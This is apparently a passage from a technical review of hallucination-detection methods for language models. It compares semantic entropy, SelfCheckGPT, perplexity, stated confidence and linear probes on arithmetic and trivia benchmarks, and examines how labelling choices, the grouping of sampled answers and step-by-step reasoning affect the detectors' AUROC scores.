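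Song and colleagues stop every output at 300 tokens. A solution cut off before its final number would probably count as wrong, even if every step so far was sound. They don't report how often this happened, but measurements by Li and colleagues suggest it may have been uncommon. With Llama-3.2-3B, sampled answers averaged about 45 tokens across four datasets including GSM8K, so the GSM8K answers can't have averaged more than about 180 tokens. Other models may write longer answers. Cut-off answers also wouldn't necessarily lower the scores, because a probe could learn to recognise an unfinished solution.

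When a test contains few errors to detect, a detector's score is unreliable but not biased up or down. *HalluScan* (2026) reports a score of 0.93 for one detector on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, based on five hallucinations in 200 answers. The 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.98 comes from repeatedly resampling those same five errors, so its narrowness doesn't show that the score is reliable.

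In their benchmark, Li and colleagues use the test data to decide whether high or low scores from each detector indicate a wrong answer. This can inflate a detector's benchmark result on mathematics when there are few wrong answers. With five wrong and 135 right answers, the counts that fit Qwen3-14B on SVAMP, a detector that assigned scores at random would get an average benchmark result of about 0.6.

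### One detector, two studies

SAPLMA, the plain supervised probe, scores 0.60 on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B in the study by Song and colleagues. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, it scores 0.83 on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, and also averages 0.83 across mathematics. The studies use different models, judges and length limits. The detectors may also have scored different kinds of output, because Li and colleagues ask for step-by-step solutions, whereas Song and colleagues generate both a direct answer and a chain of thought and don't state which one the older detectors scored.

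Procedure may not explain the whole difference, because scores also vary when the procedure is fixed. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which uses the same procedure throughout, SAPLMA scores 0.83 on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B and 0.60 with Qwen3-14B. Changing the model, which also changes the mix of right and wrong answers, shifts the score as much as changing the study does.

SAPLMA's TriviaQA scores differ just as much, at 0.62 in the study by Song and colleagues and 0.85 with Qwen3-8B in the other. Whatever the cause, scores on both tasks differ by about 0.23 between the studies, so the gap between the tasks is almost the same in each. Comparing scores from different studies is therefore a poor way to measure the gap, but differences within a study may be more reliable.

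### What testing can and cannot explain

Testing effects could plausibly explain gaps of a few hundredths, some of the probes' high scores on trivia, and a larger share of the gap when a strong model makes few mistakes. They are less likely to explain why perplexity's score drops from 0.91 to 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. Random label errors could cause the whole drop only if (1 − *a* − *b*) were about 0.66. If faulty GSM8K references were the only source of those errors, that would require the model to miss fewer than 6% of the problems, which is unlikely for a model of that size. Lucky solutions and errors in judging answers could add to the effect, but nobody has shown that they add enough to explain the drop.

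Semantic entropy's failure on GSM8K is the clearest case that bad labels can't explain. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, it scores an AUROC of 0.52 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, while SelfCheck-NLI scores 0.83 on the same answers with the same labels. No true AUROC can exceed 1, so SelfCheck-NLI's score implies that (1 − *a* − *b*) is at least 0.33/0.5, or 0.66. Semantic entropy's true score is therefore at most about 0.53. This calculation ignores sampling noise and assumes that label errors are unrelated to the scores, but semantic entropy is also near chance on the other three models tested. The weakness must be in the method, or in how this version of it handles long solutions.

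### A comparison that would separate the causes

A cleaner experiment would build both kinds of question from the same facts. For example, one could ask a model when Jane Austen was born, when Charles Dickens was born, and how many years apart they were born. The first two questions require only a look-up and the third also requires subtraction, but the people, the subject area and the form of the answer stay much the same. A numerical answer is also harder to guess than a yes or no.

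The model, prompt style and sampling settings should stay fixed, and the output limit should be long enough for every solution to finish. A program could check the final numbers while people check the steps, so that solutions with correct answers but faulty steps get their own label. The experiment would need several hundred errors of each kind, and answers of similar length where possible. Before looking at the test set, researchers should use separate data to decide whether high or low scores from each detector indicate an error.

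Detectors also need to be compared with two simple baselines on both kinds of question, answer length and a classifier that reads only the question. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend such comparisons, along with testing on a second dataset. *PARALLAX* (2026) similarly flags AUROC scores above 0.85 that are within 0.05 of a baseline that uses only the surface text.

Researchers should train probes on each kind of question and test them on both, to tell whether the probes transfer poorly or the signal in the hidden states is weak. For detectors that need no training, a gap that remains after these controls would suggest that the signal itself is the cause.

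## Why does disagreement between repeated answers miss reasoning errors?

Semantic entropy does little better than guessing on GSM8K with all four main models in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, and wrong labels can't explain this. Like every sampling-based detector, it relies on the assumption that a model without a reliable answer will give different answers when asked again. Reasoning errors could defeat it in two ways. The model may make the same mistake every time, which leaves no disagreement to measure, or its answers may reach different results that the detector can't distinguish from harmless differences in the working.

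### Semantic entropy, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues begin by sampling ten answers to the same question, with enough randomness that the model can give different ones. A second language model then sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. Finally, they add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute

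H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is a group's share of the total probability and the sum runs over the groups. For models that don't reveal probabilities, a simpler version sets *p* to the group's share of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well, and the examples below use it with natural logarithms.

Suppose someone asks a model where an obscure painter was born, and its five sampled answers are Lyon, Nantes, Lille, Dijon and Metz. Each city forms its own group with *p* = 1/5. The entropy is −5 × (1/5) log (1/5) = log 5, or about 1.61, the highest value possible with five samples.

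In one GSM8K problem, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. A model that mistakes the 18 gallons for this morning's whole yield gets a total of 168 gallons, of which she sold 144 for $504. The right answer is $616. If the model repeats this misreading in all five samples, the answers form one group with *p* = 1, and the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. Five correct answers of $616 also have an entropy of 0, so the detector gives the confident error and the correct answer the same score.

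The grouping step can go wrong even on short factual answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The grouping step put these in separate groups, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer.

### SelfCheckGPT, step by step

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares the samples with the main answer, the one the user would receive, instead of sorting them into groups. The SelfCheck-NLI version scores each sentence of that answer by how strongly the samples contradict it on average. To score the whole answer, Li and colleagues take the highest sentence score, while *When the Wrong Key Wins* averages the sentence scores.

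In another version, described in *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025), the prompt shows a language model a sample and a sentence and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all samples.

If the main answer says the painter was born in Lyon, one of the five samples above agrees with it and four contradict it. With contradiction estimates of exactly 0 or 1, the score is 0.8. If the main answer and all five samples say that Mrs. Lim earned $504, the score is 0, so SelfCheckGPT misses this confident error too.

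The two detectors treat the main answer, the one the user receives, differently when the samples disagree. Suppose four samples give $616 and one gives $504. The entropy is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, or about 0.50, whichever figure is the main answer. SelfCheckGPT gives a main answer of $616 a score of 0.2 and a main answer of $504 a score of 0.8. It therefore has an advantage when the main answer is in the minority. That is probably uncommon if researchers generate the main answer with little randomness, as Farquhar and colleagues do, because it will then usually match the majority.

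### Which errors did semantic entropy target?

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method, published in *Nature* in 2024, to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D.

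Farquhar and colleagues explicitly excluded three kinds of error from what their detector was meant to catch: consistent errors learned from bad training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. Farquhar made the same point in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the paper: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

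Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five datasets, including SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Over all 30 combinations of dataset and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers and 0.687 for a probe. The labels covered every kind of wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the method can't detect, so the researchers concluded that confabulations made up a large share of the mistakes made by models at that time.

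Their main article reports only averages over the datasets, but a later study with a similar set-up reports results for each dataset. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) report that semantic entropy scores higher on SVAMP than on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B (0.878 and 0.784) and Gemma-7B (0.841 and 0.787), but lower with Falcon-7B (0.698 and 0.791). *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) also finds higher scores on SVAMP than on TriviaQA. These results suggest that arithmetic is one of the easier subjects for semantic entropy.

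Li and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset, SVAMP. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy averages 0.51 over GSM8K and SVAMP and scores 0.52 on GSM8K alone, so its SVAMP score is about 0.50. The studies use different models and labels, and the benchmark's SVAMP test set has only 140 answers, but a difference of more than 0.3 is hard to explain as noise.

The researchers also asked the models for different kinds of answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters. Raveendran and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer and stopped the model at 50 tokens. Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step solutions.

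### Confident errors or faulty grouping?

If reasoning errors are mostly confident errors, the samples will agree on the wrong answer, and every detector that relies on disagreement should fail. If the problem is how the detector groups the samples, they still disagree more often when the model is wrong, and a detector that compares them differently should detect the disagreement.

Grouping long solutions is difficult because correct solutions can use different steps. One solution to Mrs. Lim's problem adds up all the milk to get 200 gallons and subtracts the 24 left over. Another starts with yesterday's 150 gallons, subtracts 24 to get 126, then adds this morning's 50. Both reach 176 gallons and $616, but each contains a figure that the other lacks, so an entailment check may find no entailment in either direction. If it separates all five correct solutions, the entropy is log 5, the same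 as for the five guessed cities. If it also separates all the wrong solutions, every question gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

SelfCheckGPT is less exposed to this problem because it checks for contradictions. A solution that never mentions 126 gallons doesn't contradict one that does, but a final answer of $504 contradicts one of $616.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that sameness of meaning is "trickier to apply to longer passages", which may agree on some points and not on others. To check biographies written by GPT-4, they broke each one into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of new short answers to those questions. They didn't use this procedure on mathematics.

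The table compares the AUROC of the three sampling-based detectors in *When the Wrong Key Wins* on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. SeSE is related to semantic entropy and is based on structural information theory.

| Detector | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| SeSE | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.749 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |

The GSM8K set has 471 right and 471 wrong solutions, and all three detectors were tested on the same ones. With that many solutions, a detector that guessed at random would rarely score more than about 0.04 above or below 0.5. SelfCheckGPT's 0.790 is far outside that range, so the repeated solutions contain information about errors that semantic entropy does not capture.

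This rules out the simplest form of the confident-error explanation, in which nearly all GSM8K errors repeat exactly. Suppose a fraction *c* of the wrong answers produce no disagreement at all. They get the lowest possible score, so the best they can do against a right answer is tie, which counts as half a win in the AUROC. Even if the detector ranked all the other wrong answers perfectly, its AUROC couldn't exceed 1 − *c*/2. A score of 0.790 means that *c* is at most 0.42. (The limit assumes that SelfCheckGPT's score reflects only disagreement. If the score also rises on longer solutions, more of the errors could be confident.)

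DROP questions also require inference, yet semantic entropy scores higher on them than on TriviaQA. The model wrote full solutions for GSM8K but kept its DROP answers as short as possible. This difference fits the grouping explanation well. The TriviaQA scores are a weaker reference point than usual, though, because the model was choosing between the right answer and one wrong alternative.

However, the model still makes confident errors. For each GSM8K question it got wrong, the same paper reports six more sampled answers. The model was wrong in five or six of those attempts on at least 222 of the 471 questions (47%), and in two to four on at least 94 (20%). These counts don't show how many were confident errors in the strict sense, because six different wrong numbers count the same as one wrong number repeated six times. On DROP, at least 57% of the errors were this persistent, and semantic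 entropy still scored 0.752. Persistent errors alone are evidently not enough to make semantic entropy fail, though the paper selected these cases differently on the two datasets.

The paper doesn't describe how its version of semantic entropy groups the GSM8K solutions, so the evidence that grouping is at fault is only indirect. Confident errors are a better explanation for the low scores on its questions about which of two scientists fits a description. Answers to those questions are short, and both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy score below 0.6.

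### Other ways of reading the same samples

Li and colleagues test this further by giving every sampling-based detector the same five samples. On mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy averages 0.51, while the six other detectors that use these samples average between 0.72 and 0.81. With Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy averages 0.52 and the other six between 0.66 and 0.77. The six include simple overlap in wording, the spread of the hidden states, and SAR, which weights samples by similarity in meaning instead of sorting them into groups.

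Some of these detectors may be responding to solution length. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which leave more room for differences in wording. Low overlap in wording is therefore poor evidence that the answers disagree about the result. SelfCheck-NLI, the version of SelfCheckGPT that checks for contradictions, is less open to this objection and scores highest of the six on both models.

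The Qwen3 results are less consistent. On Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy averages 0.58 on mathematics, slightly above the version of SelfCheckGPT that measures similarity between sentences. On Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy averages 0.62 and SelfCheck-NLI 0.61, but SelfCheck-NLI falls to 0.54 on GSM8K, so faulty grouping can't be the whole explanation there. Qwen3-14B may repeat its mistakes more consistently, or make too few for a reliable score.

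SelfCheck-NLI also does poorly on more advanced material. On TheoremQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it scores only 0.53, while the similarity-based version scores 0.74 on the same samples. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores are 0.56 and 0.74. Perhaps the small model that checks for contradictions can compare two sums of money but not two applications of a theorem. Whatever the reason, a low score from one sampling-based detector isn't good evidence that the model repeated its error.

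Muhammed and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on even harder problems. They had GPT-4o generate five answers to each of 998 questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The correlation between the detector's scores and the human labels was 0.30, compared with 0.78 on biographies.

The fall is probably less serious than it looks, because GPT-4o got 86% of the competition problems at least partly wrong, and such a lopsided set tends to lower a correlation. The imbalance also makes the detector's precision of 0.96 in finding wrong answers uninformative, since guessing would give 0.86. Its average precision in finding right answers is a better measure, and it shows that agreement between samples still helps identify them in competition mathematics. The detector scores 0.57, against 0.14 for guessing. On the biographies, the corresponding figures are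 0.67 and 0.27.

### Grouping by the final answer

One possible fix is to extract only the final number from each solution and compute the entropy of those numbers. The two correct solutions to Mrs. Lim's problem would then fall into the same group, and a solution that ends in $504 would fall into another. A fair test would compare this method with one that groups whole solutions, using the same samples and labels.

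The study by Raveendran and colleagues comes closest, since a brief answer to a word problem is little more than its final number. It also suggests that the grouping method matters little when answers are short. When they replaced the entailment check with a method that turns each answer into a vector and groups nearby vectors, AUROC on SVAMP fell from 0.878 to 0.868 with Llama-2-7B and from 0.698 to 0.694 with Falcon-7B.

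But asking for a brief answer may change the model's mistakes as well as make its answers easier to group. When a model has to produce a number without writing any steps, more of its mistakes may be arbitrary guesses, which semantic entropy was built to catch. The method's high scores on SVAMP could therefore come from errors that are easier to detect, answers that are easier to group, or both. Extracting the final number from full solutions would separate these possibilities, because it would make grouping easier without changing the errors.

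Even if this repair works, it suits problems that end in a number or a choice between options, but not proofs or computer programs, where two correct answers may have no short result in common. It also can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. If a model wrongly answers $504 in all five samples, the entropy is 0 however the answers are grouped.

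## What does step-by-step reasoning do to the warning signs?

GSM8K differs from TriviaQA in both subject (arithmetic instead of trivia) and output (a written solution instead of a short answer). A detector could do worse on GSM8K because arithmetic errors are hard to spot, or because writing out the steps alters the probabilities, hidden states and stated confidence that the detector relies on. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by asking models the same questions with and without a chain of thought, so a harder subject can't explain a change in AUROC.

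### A pilot on multiple-choice questions

The pilot used CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge (1,172 school science questions) and MMLU (14,042 questions from academic and professional subjects). The model either chose an option immediately or first wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning, after which a final prompt asked for its choice. In both conditions, Cheng and colleagues read the probability of each option and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. Low entropy means that most of the probability is on one option. They also used these probabilities as the detector's scores when computing AUROC.

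| Model and dataset | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 24.0 → 6.6 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 26.3 → 13.5 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 46.9 → 21.4 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 67.7 → 4.9 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3 → 72.4 | 82.6 → 5.5 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
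| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 80.7 → 10.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

When they reason step by step, both models make fewer mistakes, but their probabilities become less useful for detecting the mistakes that remain. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a larger model to write long reasoning, is an extreme case. When it reasons, its entropy is lower than Llama's on all three datasets, although it gets more questions wrong.

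The ARC-Challenge result for Llama is among the least certain, although it looks the most dramatic. Reasoning cuts the number of wrong answers from about 111 to about 27, and with so few errors the AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. The drops on MMLU are better evidence because almost 1,200 wrong answers remain for Llama and more than 3,000 for DeepSeek.

### Eight detectors on factual questions and summaries

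The main experiment covered three sets of factual questions (HaluEval, PopQA and TriviaQA) and news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, with TruthfulQA analysed separately. Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors on four models: the two above, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. They used three reasoning prompts, telling the model to think step by step, to split the question into subproblems, or to do as much as possible in each step. They labelled every answer in two ways, by matching its text to the reference and by comparing the meanings.

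The table lists scores without reasoning first. The averages cover the three factual datasets, all models with published scores and both kinds of label. They use the plain step-by-step prompt. The TriviaQA scores use the meaning-based labels.

| Detector | What it uses | Comparisons in which AUROC fell | Average on factual questions | Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 64 of 96 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
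| Sharpness | hidden states and token probabilities | 68 of 96 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Hidden score | hidden states of one answer | 53 of 96 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.66 |
| Attention score | attention within one answer | 41 of 96 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.61 |
| EigenScore | hidden states of 15 sampled answers | 48 of 96 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | contradictions with 20 sampled answers | 56 of 96 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.59 |
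| SelfCheck-Prompt | the model's judgment of whether samples support the answer | 68 of 96 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 0.59 → 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | the model's own estimate | 42 of 54 | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.59 → 0.55 |

Cheng and colleagues report that AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. Their tables contain scores for only 726 of these, because stated confidence has no scores for DeepSeek or for summaries, so the rate is about 61%. If reasoning made no difference, AUROC would fall about half the time by chance.

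Step-by-step reasoning does the most harm to detectors that ask the model to judge its own answer. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model answered incorrectly both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it also claimed to rely on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 answers for EigenScore and 1 of 20 for SelfCheck-NLI, so a faint signal remained despite the invented claim about sources.

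Cheng and colleagues conclude that the consistency-based detectors, EigenScore and SelfCheck-NLI, held up best. The results support this for EigenScore, whose score falls in exactly half of its comparisons and whose average stays about the same. SelfCheck-NLI does less well. The attention score falls least often, but its average was only 0.59 before any reasoning, so it had little room to fall, and on summaries it falls in 19 of 24 comparisons. Perplexity's average also hardly changes. Cheng and colleagues write that advanced detectors normally beat perplexity and lose this lead once the model reasons, but perplexity is already at the top of these averages without reasoning.

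The measured effect of step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on the choice of label. On the factual questions, excluding stated confidence, AUROC falls in 162 of 252 comparisons when the labels come from matching text, but in only 127, about half, when they come from comparing meanings.

Labelling answers as correct by matching their text or their meaning isn't fully reliable here. On HaluEval, the plain step-by-step prompt raises Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 30% to 37% when answers are matched by text, and from 40% to 77% when they are matched by meaning. The subproblem prompt leaves accuracy by meaning at 39%. A model is unlikely to learn that many facts from being told to think step by step, so the labels probably change with the wording of the answer, even when the questions stay the same.

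### Did reasoning hide the errors or remove the easy ones?

AUROC may also fall because reasoning corrects the mistakes that were easiest to detect. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers. Eight of them each have a 95% chance of scoring above a random right answer, and the other two each have a 50% chance. The AUROC is (8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.86. If reasoning corrects five of the eight and changes nothing else, the AUROC falls to (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.77, even though the remaining errors are no harder to detect. These values happen to match Llama's two AUROC scores on ARC-Challenge.

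This probably explains part of the pilot, where accuracy rose sharply. It fits the results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA less well. When answers are judged by meaning, the model's accuracy is 85.6% without reasoning and 85.2% with it, yet all eight detectors score lower with reasoning. The explanation fits the DeepSeek model's results on TruthfulQA even less well. The plain prompt cuts the model's share of truthful answers from 56% to 21%, and across the three prompts AUROC falls in 20 of 24 comparisons. Still, the errors may differ even when their number barely changes, since reasoning might fix some easy errors while adding new ones that are hard to detect.

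A better test uses only questions where a model chooses the same option with and without reasoning, so that the errors are the same in both conditions. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven models on MMLU. With reasoning, calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose for all seven, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. So reasoning itself inflates confidence. But this need not lower the AUROC, which depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

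Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested ranking directly on models that answer questions about images. They argue that a model's reasoning has usually reached an answer before the model writes its final one, so the probability of the final answer mostly reflects whether it agrees with the preceding text. In one example, the correct measurement is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 with or without reasoning. As the reasoning moves toward 3, the probability of that answer rises above what it was when the model answered directly.

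To check this, they masked every mention of the final answer in reasoning the model had already written, then recomputed the probability of the same answer. Their measure of ranking is 0 for random order and 1 for perfect order. On 3,900 questions that require outside knowledge about a picture, the score was 0.141 with the reasoning intact and 0.475 with the mentions masked. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. Without any reasoning, the score was 0.498.

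Both conditions contain the same right and wrong answers, so the removal of easy errors can't explain the jump from 0.141 to 0.475. This is the strongest evidence that reasoning hides the warning signs, but it comes from image questions. The method gives less clear results on mathematics, where masking random words also did substantial damage, perhaps because it broke the calculations.

In most cases, reasoning did not make agreement between sampled answers a less reliable warning sign. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, the ranking score for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684 when Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned, while the score for answer probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219. Welch and colleagues compared only the final answers, which avoids semantic entropy's difficulty in grouping whole solutions. Agreement did become less reliable on pictures of cat and dog breeds, where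 reasoning also lowered accuracy.

### How an average can hide one bad step

Welch and colleagues took probabilities from the final answer alone. A detector that averages over the whole solution has a further problem, which a made-up example illustrates. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.99 except one, the token where it goes wrong, which gets 0.2. The negative logarithm is about 0.01 for each ordinary token and 1.61 for the bad one. In a five-token answer, the mean is

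(1.61 + 4 × 0.01)/5 ≈ 0.33

which is 33 times the value for an answer with no bad token. In a 200-token solution, it is

(1.61 + 199 × 0.01)/200 ≈ 0.018

The normal level is 0.01, so the bad step barely raises the mean. Harmless uncertainty can easily raise it more. A correct solution of the same length with three tokens at 0.5, perhaps where the model could have written "so", "thus" or "therefore", has a mean of about 0.020. A detector based on perplexity would rank that correct solution as riskier than the wrong one.

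Real solutions contain many such dips. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, used a small reasoning model to sample 16 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH and GSM8K. Confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong solutions, although wrong ones contained somewhat more of these words.

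Mallappa then tested a common score that averages confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average. Most of the GSM8K solutions were shorter than one window, so their score was the mean confidence over the whole solution. At distinguishing right from wrong solutions to the same problem, the score had an AUROC of 0.59 on MATH and 0.63 on GSM8K. Ranking solutions by length alone, with shorter ones treated as more likely to be right, gave 0.72 and 0.64. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score performed at chance on both datasets.

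If averaging hides the bad step, shorter windows should help. They did on MATH, where the best window reached 0.68, but not on GSM8K. Averaging is therefore only part of the problem, at least for this 1.5-billion-parameter model.

These results are compatible with perplexity's score of 0.77 on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. That score compares solutions to different problems, so it can be raised by perplexity being higher on hard problems, where mistakes are more common. Mallappa compares solutions to the same problem, which removes this effect. Perplexity may be fairly good at identifying risky problems but poor at telling a wrong solution from a right one.

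### How an early false claim survives review

A bad step may not have a low probability. Once a false claim is in the text, the model computes every later token partly from it, and later steps can follow validly from it. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that token probabilities predict the final result less reliably as a solution goes on, with calibration error rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

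Lu, Liu and colleagues (*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2025) traced how false claims spread through DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used questions about RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the correct answers are on record. One question was which earlier document RFC 3866 had replaced. RFC 3866 concerns language tags in a directory protocol, but the model incorrectly described it as a change to email header fields.

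The model then reviewed its work at length, writing "Wait" several times and considering three older email standards. It went on to produce what it presented as the official page for RFC 3866, with an author, a date and the false title. According to this invented page, the document only updated an earlier email standard, so the model concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing. That conclusion follows from the page, but the model never rechecked what RFC 3866 is about, which was the one claim that needed checking, and instead invented evidence for it.

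Repairing such a chain proved difficult. Lu and colleagues inserted a correction before, at or after the first false claim and let a smaller DeepSeek model continue. The continuation accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucination. Earlier corrections had more effect. The smaller model may have learned less about RFCs than the one that began the reasoning, so some of these failures could be due to missing information rather than the influence of the earlier text.

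Some warning signs became more common. Reasoning that led to a consistently wrong answer contained an average of 37 hedging words, such as "perhaps", against 17 in reasoning that led to a right one, and the difference remains after allowing for length. The final answers were shorter, at 211 tokens against 621, and Lu and colleagues describe them as overly confident. A reader who sees only the answer would miss the hedging. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the structured, coherent prose of reasoning models can make hallucinations more credible. Newer detectors, including RACE, ARS and HALT, use the chain of thought as evidence.

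However, the comparison of hedging is confounded by the type of question. The questions with wrong answers mostly asked for a specific number or date, while those with right answers asked why something was so. A model may say "perhaps" more often when trying to recall a document number than when explaining a design, whether or not its answer is correct. Lu and colleagues also judged the model's growing confidence by reading its reasoning and did not measure that confidence.

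Lu and colleagues tested seven detectors on this material. The five that don't compare whole sampled answers scored between 0.41 and 0.53, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.85. Semantic entropy's score is surprising because the method relies on sampled answers differing, and the researchers had selected many errors that DeepSeek-R1 repeated in at least four of five attempts. However, they ran the detectors on a smaller model, which may not have repeated those errors as consistently.

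### When reasoning improves stated confidence

Having a model review its answer can also make its stated confidence more reliable. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. Each model answered a question, reasoned about how sure it was, and then stated its confidence. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.68 for GLM-4 to 0.78 for its reasoning counterpart, although the two models' accuracy was nearly the same (81% and 82%).

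The largest gain on TriviaQA, from 0.65 to 0.81 with Qwen3's thinking mode on, needs checking because the scores printed for Qwen3 in that mode are identical to those of another model, QwQ, in every column. This looks like a copying error.

Cheng and colleagues found the opposite for stated confidence, but most of their models were ordinary ones following a short instruction to reason. The Matthau example shows how such reasoning can become a list of justifications. The models that Yoon and colleagues studied instead considered alternatives and backtracked. When the researchers removed those parts of the reasoning, calibration got worse. When they used examples to teach ordinary models to reason in the same way, those models' calibration improved.

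The improvement mostly extends to mathematics. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, five of the six reasoning models had a higher AUROC than their ordinary counterparts, but GLM's was lower (0.63 versus 0.68 on the harder set). Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tends to state 95% confidence if the result it calculated is among the options, and 85% if it has to choose the nearest one. A result that isn't among the options indicates a mistake, and open-ended problems don't provide this clue.

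## Does a probe trained on factual questions work on reasoning?

A probe learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and answers to short factual questions are the easiest to mark. *OpenHalDet* doesn't show whether a probe trained on trivia also catches errors in mathematics, because Li and colleagues trained each probe on the dataset they tested it on. Studies that train probes on one kind of task and test them on another have had mixed results. Some probes trained on trivia do barely better than guessing on word problems, but a probe trained to spot invented names and dates also detects wrong answers in competition mathematics.

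### How to train a linear probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest methods. They gave a model a question and saved its hidden state at the question's last token, before the model had written anything. Then they let the model answer and marked the answer against the reference. After thousands of questions, they averaged the hidden states that preceded right answers (μ₁) and those that preceded wrong ones (μ₀). The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

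w = μ₁ − μ₀

A new question with hidden state h gets a score for how far it lies along that direction, starting from the midpoint m between the two averages:

score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

This example uses two numbers, though real hidden states contain thousands. If μ₁ = (4, 3) and μ₀ = (1, −1), then w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and m = (2.5, 1). For a question with h = (4.5, 2), h − m = (2, 1), so the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. A positive score puts the question on the side of the right answers, so a hallucination detector would reverse the sign.

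The probe in this example can fail on another task. Suppose right and wrong answers there differ along the direction (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the probe's direction, (3, 4). The old probe then gives both groups the same average score, although a new probe could separate them. If the difference is instead reversed, to (−3, −4), the old probe ranks the answers backwards.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to read. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared layers on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and kept the best one, which was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Other studies read a different token or fit the probe by logistic regression, which adjusts w and a constant b until σ(w · h + b) matches the labels as closely as possible, where σ turns any number into a probability.

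### From trivia to word problems

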